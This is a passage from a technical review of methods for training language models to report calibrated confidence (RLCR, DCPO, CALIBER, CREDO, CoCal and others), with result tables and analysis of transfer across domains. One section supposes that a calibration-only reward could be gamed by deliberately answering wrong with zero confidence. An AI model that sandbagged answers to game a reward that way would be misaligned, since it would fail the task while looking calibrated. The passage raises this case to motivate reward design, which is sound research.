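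CoCA, from *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), has the model write its confidence before its answer. It scores the confidence by its squared error against the group's success rate and, like DCPO, computes separate advantages for the confidence and the answer.

### Why the reward for correct answers stays

If training rewarded only calibration, the model could earn the highest reward by answering every question wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. An honest attempt at a question with m = 0.6 and no further evidence earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. All the methods above therefore also reward correct answers.

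In RLCR's formula, the two parts interact. If the model states the best number, q, its expected reward for a trace is

q − q(1 − q) = q²

Deliberate failure now scores 0, the lowest value. But averaging q² over traces rewards knowing whether an answer is right as well as getting it right. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 60% of the time and gives no sign of whether it worked. It scores 0.6² = 0.36. Another is right only 50% of the time but always shows whether its answer is right. It scores 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5, so training would favor the less accurate one. Reversing the order in this example takes a weight above 2.4 on correct answers, so doubling the weight isn't enough.

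DCPO avoids this trade-off on paper, because the reasoning tokens get no credit for calibration. Its two objectives still change the same weights, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that their gradients conflict. Studies disagree about how much accuracy is lost in practice:

| Comparison | Plain RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBER*, 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | 83.3% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
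| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, mathematics | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |

The large accuracy gaps in the last row may not be reliable, because four of its five benchmarks have only 30 to 45 problems each, and the three models were within a point of each other on the fifth, which has 500. *CALIBER* tested a simplified DCPO with a squared-error reward and no separate advantages. RLCR was less accurate than plain RLVR in all four rows, which is consistent with the q² argument, although none of these studies tested that argument.

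### CALIBER

The team at Cohere Labs behind *CALIBER* applied the two derivations directly. The model writes one number before it reasons and another after it answers. The reward for each response is

R = z + format + [1 − (c_before − p̂)²] + [1 − (c_after − z)²]

The "format" term is 1 if the response has all its parts and valid numbers. The four terms have equal weight.

The team tested a 7B model based on Command R7B and a 30B model based on North Mini Code. After learning the output format, both trained for 500 steps, with 32 responses per question, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The team chose problems that an 8B Llama model solves between 0% and 70% of the time, so that most groups of responses would contain both right and wrong answers.

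Training on all the terms at once failed. GRPO adds the rewards together before comparing responses, and every response in a group has the same target for its early number. If two responses state 0.80 and 0.85 and the success rate is 0.5, their rewards for the early number differ by only 0.03, while the correctness reward differs by 1 between right and wrong answers. The correctness reward swamps the signal for the early number, and the numbers collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

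The team solved this with a warm-up stage that rewarded only the format and the early number. It took 400 of the 500 steps for the 7B model and 100 for the 30B model. The later stage added rewards for the answer and the second number.

For the baselines, the team reimplemented the earlier methods under shared settings and marked the simplified ones "lite". On 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind, the results were:

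| Method | 7B: ECE | 7B: Brier | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: Brier | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.144 | 0.609 |
| Plain RLVR | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
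| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

The trained models had similar accuracy, from 78.0% to 80.1% for the 7B model and from 81.7% to 83.3% for the 30B model. CALIBER's figures, here and below, are for the number written after the answer. The team chose each method's best checkpoint using these same 1,000 problems, so every method's figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

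CALIBER clearly leads for the 7B model, with an ECE about half that of the next best method. For the 30B model, its ECE is only 0.007 lower than RLCR's, and RLCR has a better Brier score and AUROC.

The 30B model trained with CoCA-lite has a misleadingly low ECE. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would get by always stating its average accuracy, and its AUROC is near chance. These results aren't a fair test of CoCA, because CoCA-lite drops the separate advantages that preserve the training signal for the early confidence number.

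COREA-lite also did better than the derivation suggests. In a group of 32, its target gives the evidence in the trace a weight of only 1/32, yet it ranked the 7B model's answers better than RLCR did. Most of the AUROC comes from separating easy questions from hard ones, and a less noisy target seems to help more with this than the evidence from the trace does.

#### Swapping the targets

To test whether matching each number to its target matters, the team trained a version with the targets exchanged, so that the early number learned from single outcomes and the late number from the group's success rate:

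| Model | Version | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Swapped | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.790 |
| 7B | Matched | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 |
| 30B | Swapped | 0.087 | 0.127 | 0.739 |
| 30B | Matched | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

For the 7B model, the swapped version was about as good as the matched one, and it had a lower ECE and Brier score than every method that outputs only one number. CALIBER's gain there must come mostly from outputting two numbers or from training in stages, rather than from matching the targets. At 30B, the matched version did better, but its warm-up was 100 steps and the swapped version's was 400, which may explain part of the gap. Matching helped more consistently on other kinds of questions.

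#### The gap between the two numbers

The change from the early number to the late one should reflect what the model learned from its own reasoning. In one example, a problem asks for the number of ways to join 20 points on a circle with 10 chords that don't cross. The 7B model started at 0.30, recognized the problem as a standard counting result during its reasoning, and ended at 0.70 with the right answer. In another, it set up the wrong equation for the spread of a flu, found that neither 13 nor 14 solved it, answered 14 anyway, and went from 0.80 to 0.30. On the held-out problems, the averages were:

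| Model and answers | Before reasoning | After the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, right | 0.785 | 0.835 | +0.050 |
| 7B, wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 | −0.081 |
| 30B, right | 0.936 | 0.868 | −0.068 |
| 30B, wrong | 0.912 | 0.646 | −0.266 |

Both models lowered their confidence more, or raised it less, when the answer was wrong, but a change of the same size means something different in each. The 7B model's early confidence averages about 0.75, close to its accuracy of 78.0%, and is already higher on questions that it goes on to answer correctly. The 30B model's early confidence averages about 0.93, against an accuracy of 81.7%, and barely differs between right and wrong answers. Its confidence falls mainly because it starts too high. A drop of 0.07 in the 30B model doesn't suggest that an answer is wrong, because that is its average drop when it answers correctly.

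The 30B model's early number is thus a poor estimate of marginal accuracy, although its target was correct. The model spent 400 of its 500 steps in the later stage, where the signal for the early number is weak, so the benefit of the warm-up may have worn off.

### Reading the number instead of sampling it

All of these methods have the model write its confidence as text, which Fan and colleagues argue makes calibration harder to learn, whatever the reward. Random variation in the written number adds its variance to the expected squared error. For example, if the right confidence is 0.6 and the model writes 0.4 half of the time and 0.8 the other half, its average is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.6. The model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation. In Fan and colleagues' tests, models did settle on a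 few values, effectively fewer than ten, and used the same values for right and wrong answers.

The other drawback is that the reward scores only the sampled number and doesn't indicate whether a slightly higher or lower one would have been better. Training can get that information only when the model samples other numbers, and the experiments with CalibSFT showed that overconfident models seldom do.

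Their method, CREDO (Confidence Readout), reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a short written analysis of what might be wrong with it, the model reaches the position for its confidence. The confidence is the share of probability on the "high" token:

c = p(high) / (p(high) + p(low)) = σ(s_high − s_low)

Here s is the score that the model gives each token before converting scores to probabilities. If the two scores differ by 0.4, the confidence c is 0.60. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and is computed without sampling, so training can adjust it directly with a squared-error loss against the target t. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference is 2(c − t) · c(1 − c), which gives the direction and size of the correction. CREDO uses the half-and-half target in groups of eight, so its ideal output is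 still a blend of q and m.

CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. It weights each response by |z − c|, the gap between the outcome and the confidence, so a confident mistake or an unexpected success counts more than a response that went as predicted. In mathematics, accuracy was 75.3% with this weighting, 72.1% without it, and 71.7% with plain GRPO.

These are results from one training run of each method on Qwen3-8B, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems:

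| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, stated number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 | 0.195 |
| Two-token readout, trained through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.252 |
| Plain GRPO with a separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |

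The model in the fourth row has the same readout as CREDO but learns only from a reward, and its ECE is the worst in the table. Direct training also does badly without the readout. When Fan and colleagues kept direct training but computed confidence from the probabilities of the digits the model might write, instead of from the two tokens, accuracy was 67.6%, ECE 0.251 and AUROC 0.671. CREDO's results depend on both the readout and direct training. The method in the fifth row adds a small predictor to a model trained only for accuracy, and it gets most of CREDO's improvement in calibration.

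Fan and colleagues also replaced the number written by each RLCR- and DCPO-trained model with the probability-weighted average of the numbers it might have written. Over three training runs in mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR and from 0.848 to 0.858 for DCPO. ECE barely changed for RLCR (0.159 to 0.163) and fell from 0.217 to 0.188 for DCPO. Random variation in the written number therefore worsens the ranking slightly, but most of the calibration error comes from what the models learned.

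A continuous number also makes it easier to choose a cutoff. In mathematics, CREDO's confidences gave 372 possible cutoffs, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. When each system answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO was right on 98.6%, DCPO on 95.8% and RLCR on 95.2%. However, the probability isn't written in the reply, so someone who sees only the text gets one of two tokens.

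### A companion trained on the same responses

The separate predictor in the fifth row resembles CoCal (Companion Confidence Calibration), the method in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. CoCal leaves the reinforcement learning unchanged, with correctness as the only reward. It saves the responses' hidden states and the checker's verdicts, and uses them to train a small four-layer network with a squared-error loss. Training this network doesn't change the language model's weights, so it can't reduce the model's accuracy.

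The network takes as input the final layer's hidden state at the last token, joined with the average of that layer's states over the whole response. Using the last token alone worked about as well. Training Qwen3-8B for 120 steps, with 256 questions per step and eight responses per question, produced 245,760 labeled responses.

There are two versions of the target. The "binary" version uses the outcome z. The "group" version uses the group's success rate if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, to separate reliable successes from lucky ones. The group target isn't a probability of being right. For a question with m = 0.6 and eight responses, it averages

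m² + m(1 − m)/8 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39

A network that learned it perfectly would be underconfident on every question the model sometimes gets wrong, which probably explains why the researchers found this version more conservative.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results after 120 steps were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLVR, stated number | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
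| Plain RLVR, agreement over 10 samples | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| CoCal, group target | 63.8% | 0.103 | 0.884 |
| CoCal, binary target | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

The binary version ranked answers nearly as well as agreement over ten samples and added 0.2 milliseconds of compute per response. BASC, whose score was trained on only 200 questions, did much worse than sampled agreement. CoCal's result suggests that the small training set was a large part of the reason. But CoCal also had an answer key, and its comparisons were easier because its benchmarks range from fairly basic problems to very hard ones.

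The same approach works before the model reasons, using the hidden state at the end of the question as the input and the group's success rate as the target. That version had an ECE of 0.124 and an AUROC of 0.785. CoCal's main limitation is that it needs the model's hidden states. It also does not improve the confidence that the model writes in its replies.

### Estimates that go stale

Marginal accuracy depends on both the question and the model, and reinforcement learning changes the model. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 25.0% before training to 39.3% after 40 steps, 44.0% after 80 and 47.3% after 120. Confidence estimates that were perfectly calibrated before training would be about 22 points too low on average by the end if they were not updated.

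A group's success rate avoids this problem as a target because each step draws new responses from the current model. The learned confidence can still lag behind the target while accuracy is changing, and it stops following the target once calibration training ends, so any later training that changes the model's accuracy leaves the confidence out of date.

The researchers measured this by training the companion on responses from the first 40, 80 or 120 steps and testing it on the model from each of the other two stages. Over the six combinations, ECE was between 0.092 and 0.119 and AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893, so testing on a different stage caused little loss. The companion's input probably helps, since the hidden states of a finished response change as the model improves. An estimate made from the question alone uses less information and might become outdated faster, but the experiment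 didn't include one. The companion's estimates were also better than the stated confidence of models trained with DCPO. For RLCR, which has the model write extra text about its uncertainty, the benefit was less consistent after the first 40 steps.

CoCal, trained on old responses, did better than an otherwise identical network trained on 245,760 new responses from the final model, with an ECE of 0.096 against 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.872. Sampling the new responses took another 14 hours. In theory, the old responses should make worse labels, because they record the successes and failures of a weaker model.

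Part of CoCal's lower ECE may come from two errors that cancel out. Labels from a weaker model push confidence down, while test problems harder than the training problems make a predictor overconfident. Average confidence was 0.644 for CoCal and 0.711 for the other network, against an accuracy of 63.8%. The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. On the 2025 AIME problems, where the model was right 34.7% of the time, CoCal had the lower ECE, at 0.147 against 0.245. On the 2023 AMC problems, where the model was right 85.8% of the time, CoCal was underconfident and had the higher ECE, at 0.118 against 0.083. This explains the gain in AUROC less well, because lowering every confidence by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The early responses contain more mistakes, and the companion may have learned more from them about what a wrong answer looks like.

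## How well the estimates transfer to other domains

A confidence estimate can also go wrong when the model stays the same but the questions change. Its ranking of answers, which AUROC measures, can hold up even if its probability scale, which ECE measures, does not, and vice versa. An estimate that keeps only its ranking can still identify the least reliable half of the answers, but a fixed cutoff such as 0.9 no longer corresponds to a known accuracy.

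### How a change in difficulty breaks the scale

Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated on questions that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, and someone then uses it where the model is right 7% of the time. Suppose also that only this base rate has changed, so right answers get the same mix of scores as before, and so do wrong answers. If the predictor gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.5, then 1,000 questions of each kind might look like this:

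| Questions | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 70% right | 450 right, 50 wrong | 250 right, 250 wrong | 90% | 50% |
| New, 7% right | 45 right, 155 wrong | 25 right, 775 wrong | 22.5% | 3.1% |

On the new questions, a score of 0.50 should be about 0.03. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.51, but the AUROC is 0.74 in both rows because it compares the scores of right answers with those of wrong answers, and the scores within each group have not changed.

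Bayes' theorem gives the correction for any score. It works on the odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [new accuracy / (1 − new accuracy)] / [old accuracy / (1 − old accuracy)]

The same multiplier, (0.07/0.93)/(0.70/0.30) or about 0.032, corrects the odds for every score. It lowers a score of 0.5 (odds of 1) to a probability of 0.03 (odds of 0.032), and a score of 0.9 (odds of 9) to a probability of 0.225 (odds of 0.29).

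Accuracy can also fall sharply without harming calibration. If the new set contains more questions that the predictor already scores low, and each kind of question keeps its old chance of success, the scores fall along with the accuracy. The TriviaQA probe of Xi and colleagues came close to this on other factual questions. Qwen's accuracy fell from 72.9% on TriviaQA to 6.6% on SimpleQA Verified, nearly the same drop as in the example, but the probe's ECE there was 0.075, compared with 0.51 in the example. The probe's scores reflected most of the added difficulty on their own. How well a predictor's scores can do this depends on how much the new questions resemble the old ones.

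### New questions on a familiar subject

Kale tested transfer at two distances with his question-only probes. His nine benchmarks fall into three domains: factual recall, logic and mathematics. For the shorter distance, he trained on benchmarks from one domain and tested on another from the same domain. For the longer one, he trained in one domain and tested in a different one. These are ECE values averaged over his five models, for the probe trained on right/wrong labels and the one trained by a teacher that reads the finished answer:

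| Tested on | Training examples | Right/wrong labels | Teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 25 | 0.303 | 0.265 |
| Same dataset | 500 | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Other dataset, same domain | 25 | 0.407 | 0.398 |
| Other dataset, same domain | 500 | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| Other domain | 25 | 0.567 | 0.603 |
| Other domain | 500 | 0.601 | 0.561 |

With 500 examples, moving to a new dataset in the same domain raised ECE by 0.08 to 0.09, and the teacher's labels kept most of their advantage. Transfer was strongest for factual recall and weakest for mathematics. More training data also helped on the new dataset, so the probes were learning something that datasets in the same domain share.

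Kale sampled the data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the examples. This made the test easier in one respect, because it kept the datasets' base rates close together and removed most of the effect in the worked example. On such data, a predictor that always said 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than any value in the table. Unlike a constant, the probes can rank questions, but they were poorly calibrated even in the domain they were trained on.

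Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their question-only probe on TriviaQA. It transferred to other factual datasets but did poorly on questions that need mathematical reasoning. Earlier, Kossen and colleagues found that their entropy probes and correctness probes did about equally well on familiar data, but the entropy probes generalized better to unfamiliar datasets. A plausible reason is that the entropy label depends only on how the model's own answers vary, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model, and the link between that variation and correctness differs from one dataset to the next.

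Under a shift in the data, BASC, Zollo and colleagues' method that trains on pairs of answers, had an average ECE of 0.110, compared with 0.175 for token probabilities and 0.074 for agreement over 100 samples. BASC closed about two thirds of the gap between token probabilities and sampling. On data like its training data, it had been slightly better calibrated than the 100 samples. The sampling estimate isn't learned from training data, so a change of domain affects it only through how well agreement tracks correctness in the new domain.

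### From trivia to mathematics and code

Kale's probes failed to transfer between domains. Their ECE stayed between 0.55 and 0.63 at every training size from 25 to 500 examples, with either kind of label, so neither the teacher nor more examples from the wrong domain helped. A predictor would get an ECE of 0.6 if it claimed certainty on every question in a set where the model is right 40% of the time.

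He concludes that the hidden states contain no signal of confidence that works across such different kinds of reasoning. The result supports a weaker claim, because he reports only ECE for this test, and ECE doesn't measure how well the probe ranks problems. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of features plus a constant. If the hidden states of math problems are all offset in one direction from those of trivia questions, the sum shifts for every math problem. The probabilities can then pile up near 0 or 1 while the order of the problems stays informative. AUROC for the same probes would show whether the ranking failed too.

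Kadavath and colleagues reported both ranking and overall error, so their results separate the two failures better. They trained P(IK), their question-only predictor, on TriviaQA alone and then on four tasks together. GSM8K was in neither training set. With the 52-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Tested on | AUROC, TriviaQA only | Brier, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
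|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest case in which a predictor's ranking of problems transfers but its probabilities do not. A predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia, presumably because long sums are plainly harder than short ones. But its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic.

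Both properties failed on LAMBADA. The predictor gave nearly every passage a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. It was underconfident on most of the unfamiliar tasks. Transfer improved with model size, since the AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks generally rose from the 800-million-parameter model to the 52-billion-parameter one.

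Adding three more tasks to a training set of only trivia raised the predictor's AUROC on GSM8K, which it had not trained on, from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration also improved, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues warn against reading much into the GSM8K Brier scores, because the model fails most of those problems and a predictor can get a good Brier score by giving low scores throughout.

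#### A trivia probe on competition mathematics

Xi and colleagues moved their probe from TriviaQA to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, without any retraining or recalibration. They also tested the student that they had fine-tuned on the probe's scores. For Qwen3-14B:

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 94.4% | 0.045 | 0.638 | 0.052 |
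| Original model, TriviaQA probe | 94.4% | 0.398 | 0.864 | 0.236 |
| Student trained on unedited responses, stated | 89.7% | 0.081 | 0.718 | 0.101 |
| Student trained on probe scores, stated | 90.4% | 0.053 | 0.872 | 0.077 |

The probe ranked the answers far better than the model's stated confidence did, but its scores were useless as probabilities. The stated confidence has a low ECE only because the model nearly always writes a high number and is nearly always right. The stated confidence's Brier score of 0.052 is about what the model would get by writing 94% every time.

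Xi and colleagues point out that they fitted the probe's scale on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 73%, and used it on MATH-500, where accuracy was 94%, but that difference explains only a small part of the error. If the probe is calibrated on TriviaQA, its accuracy and Brier score there imply an average score of about 0.89 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. With the same averages on MATH-500, mean confidence would be about 0.86, which is 0.09 below the accuracy, but the actual gap was 0.398. So the probe must also give math answers lower scores than trivia answers, even when both are right. The correction from the worked example would still remove most of the error, because it raises every score. A score of 0.55, roughly the probe's average on MATH-500, would become about 0.88.

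The student did not have this fault, although its training labels came from the same kind of probe. It kept the probe's ranking and had a reasonable scale. Its starting checkpoint may already tend to write high numbers on math problems, which would explain the scale and why the student trained on unedited responses also did reasonably well on ECE. Accuracy is so close to 100% that a confident model can easily look calibrated on this test. Xi and colleagues treat the test as a reference point and claim calibration only for factual questions. They cite Jang and colleagues, who trained on GSM8K word problems and tested on MATH-500 and on ARC, a set of school science questions, as finding that calibration doesn't carry over between families of tasks.

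#### Swapping mathematics and code

Fan and colleagues took models that had learned to state their confidence through reinforcement learning in one subject, either mathematics or programming, and tested them in the other. Averaged over three training runs with Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Trained on | ECE, same subject | ECE, other subject | AUROC, same subject | AUROC, other subject |
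|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | code | 0.182 | 0.335 | 0.753 | 0.734 |
| RLCR | code | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | code | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| Plain GRPO | mathematics | 0.199 | 0.315 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| RLCR | mathematics | 0.159 | 0.228 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| DCPO | mathematics | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.848 | 0.746 |

All six models lost between 0.05 and 0.15 in calibration. The ranking was less affected, especially for models trained on code. Part of the calibration loss for the models trained on mathematics probably comes from the base rate. They were right on about 70% of their own benchmarks and about 50% of the programming ones, while the models trained on code were right on about 57% of their own and 54% of the mathematics ones. But RLCR lost more calibration going from code to mathematics than in the other direction, so the base rate can't explain all of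 the loss.

Some of the loss in ranking comes from having the model write a single number. When Fan and colleagues replaced DCPO's written number with the probability-weighted average of the numbers it might have written, its AUROC on the unfamiliar math problems rose from 0.755 to 0.835. The same change had added only 0.01 on familiar math problems. The code-trained model could still distinguish good math answers from bad ones, but the single number it wrote was too coarse or too variable to show this. Averaging hardly changed the calibration, with an ECE of 0.203 against 0.205.

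CREDO, the paper's own method, transferred better. Trained on code, it had an ECE of 0.117 and a Brier score of 0.142 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 and 0.186 for RLCR, the best of the other methods. *CALIBER* also found that matching each estimate to its own target helped more consistently on unfamiliar questions.

### Training on several domains

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* is the most thorough test of transfer for stated confidence. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on three sources with different subjects and answer formats:

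- MMLU-Pro, with multiple-choice questions at college level in 14 fields
- GSM8K, with word problems that have a whole number as the answer
- TriviaQA, with short written answers

They then tested the models on three benchmarks not used in training. The first was a version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite a common misconception, with two options per question. The second was MetaMedQA, which has medical questions with six options, including "none of the above" and "I don't know". The third was a set of 25 multiple-choice tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems.

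Each training target was the agreement among ten samples, converted to observed accuracy, plus a little random noise. The noise didn't measurably change AUROC or ECE, but it increased the number of different confidence values GPT-4.1-mini gave on TriviaQA from 12 to 81. The models gave their answers and confidence values without a reasoning trace, so the results may not hold for reasoning models.

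#### What the untrained models' errors measure

Before fine-tuning, both models stated a confidence of around 0.9 for almost everything. The tables show this indirectly, since accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.88 and 0.96 for both models on all six test sets. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, was right on 21% of the GSM8K questions with an ECE of 0.75, and on 81% of TruthfulQA with an ECE of 0.10. The initial ECE is therefore roughly 0.9 minus the accuracy, and reflects the difficulty of the test more than the model's judgment.

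The headline result is that, on the three training domains, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by 0.57 on average and raised its AUROC by 0.17. But the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, to get a more even spread of labels. This made the sets harder, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 54% to 31%. With the original mix of questions, the model's ECE before fine-tuning would have been around 0.37 instead of 0.61, so the improvement would have been smaller.

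#### Results on unseen domains

On the unseen benchmarks, the gains for GPT-4.1-mini shrank to 0.03 for ECE and 0.05 for AUROC. The table also covers Llama and a version of the training that adds a second confidence task, described below:

| Model and test | AUROC before | AUROC, number only | AUROC, both tasks | ECE before | ECE, number only | ECE, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
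| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Training on the number alone improved the ranking in all six rows, by 0.01 to 0.17. For both models, the scale improved on medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA.

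The models are most accurate on TruthfulQA, at about 80%. In the training data, GPT-4.1-mini answered 21% to 49% of the questions correctly and Llama 29% to 64%. Training on hard questions teaches a model to give lower estimates, which helps where it used to be overconfident. On an easy benchmark, a constant estimate of 0.9 was already nearly correct, so lowering it makes the estimates worse. This is the reverse of the worked example and probably the main reason for the increase. Removing consistent questions adds to the effect, because it lowered accuracy in the training data but not on the unseen benchmarks, which kept their natural mix of questions.

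#### One source at a time

The researchers also trained on each source separately and tested on the other two. The ECE values, with the home domain in bold, were:

| Model and test | Before | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | **0.05** | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.16 | **0.04** | 0.38 | 0.06 |
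| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.10 | **0.08** | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | **0.06** | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.33 | **0.04** | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.19 | **0.11** | 0.08 |

Transfer depended heavily on which dataset the model was trained on and which it was tested on. A model trained on MMLU-Pro predicted its accuracy on TriviaQA slightly better than one trained on TriviaQA itself, but training on TriviaQA gave the worst results on the other two datasets. The models were most accurate on TriviaQA, so training on it led them to overestimate their accuracy on GSM8K. TriviaQA also had only 800 training questions, compared with 2,000 for the others. MMLU-Pro covers many fields, which may make it better training data.

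Ranking transferred less well than these figures suggest. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.53 before training, 0.76 after training on GSM8K, and only 0.61 and 0.63 after training on the other sources. Much of the improvement in ECE on other domains came from the models stating lower confidence. Training GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA also cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%. Testing on another domain can therefore show that fine-tuning has damaged the answers as well as the confidence. Every estimate of marginal accuracy made before the fine-tuning would then be out of date.

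Training on all three sources matched the results of training on each source alone, so the domains didn't interfere with one another. It therefore makes sense to collect labels from every domain where the model will be used, if possible. It is less clear whether training on several sources helps with a domain that none of them covers. The researchers conclude that it does, because in the second confidence task single-source training brought little improvement on the other two sources, while training on all three improved the ranking on the unseen benchmarks. This comparison is indirect because the test sets differ. The GSM8K result from Kadavath and colleagues is more direct evidence, because the test stayed the same while the number of training sources grew from one to four.

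#### Transfer between two ways of expressing confidence

In the second task, the model sees two questions and is asked to pick the one it is more likely to get right. The training label was the question with the higher agreement among its ten sampled answers, so the two tasks draw on the same information. The researchers measured how often the model picked the question with higher agreement and, for pairs where it answered exactly one question correctly, how often it picked that question.

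Training GPT-4.1-mini on pairs raised its first score by 0.12 on the training benchmarks and 0.07 on the unseen ones, and its second score by 0.05 on both. But training on one task did not improve the other. After training on pairs, the model's stated numbers on the unseen benchmarks were no better than before, as ECE did not change and AUROC fell by 0.02. After training on numbers, its choices between pairs did not improve either (−0.02 and 0.00).

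The researchers interpret this as two separate routines instead of two expressions of one signal. But the signal may be shared, and fine-tuning may mostly teach the model to express it in one particular format. Training would then have taught the model to turn its uncertainty into a number after one prompt and into a choice after another, without changing the uncertainty itself. Probing the hidden states before and after each kind of training could distinguish these explanations.

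Training on both tasks together gave the best results. On the unseen benchmarks, it raised both models' AUROC by 0.03 over training on numbers alone and lowered ECE by 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.03 for Llama. For choices between pairs, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's first score from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered Llama's from 0.69 to 0.66. The combined training also used thousands more examples, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the variety of tasks.

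### Recalibrating with a few labels from the new domain

When the estimates still rank questions well in a new domain but are miscalibrated, a small number of graded answers from that domain can correct much of the error. If only the base rate has changed, the user needs just the new accuracy. Fifty graded answers estimate an accuracy of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.065, and 200 answers reduce the standard error to 0.032. Many of the calibration errors above are between 0.1 and 0.4, so even a rough correction would help. If the shift has another cause, as for the TriviaQA probe on MATH-500, the user can fit the correction directly to the scores and outcomes. That probe's AUROC of 0.864 is high enough for recalibration to help a lot, though Xi and colleagues didn't try it. Recalibration can do little for P(IK) on LAMBADA after training on trivia, because with an AUROC of 0.606 even the best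 correction would give nearly the same probability to every question.

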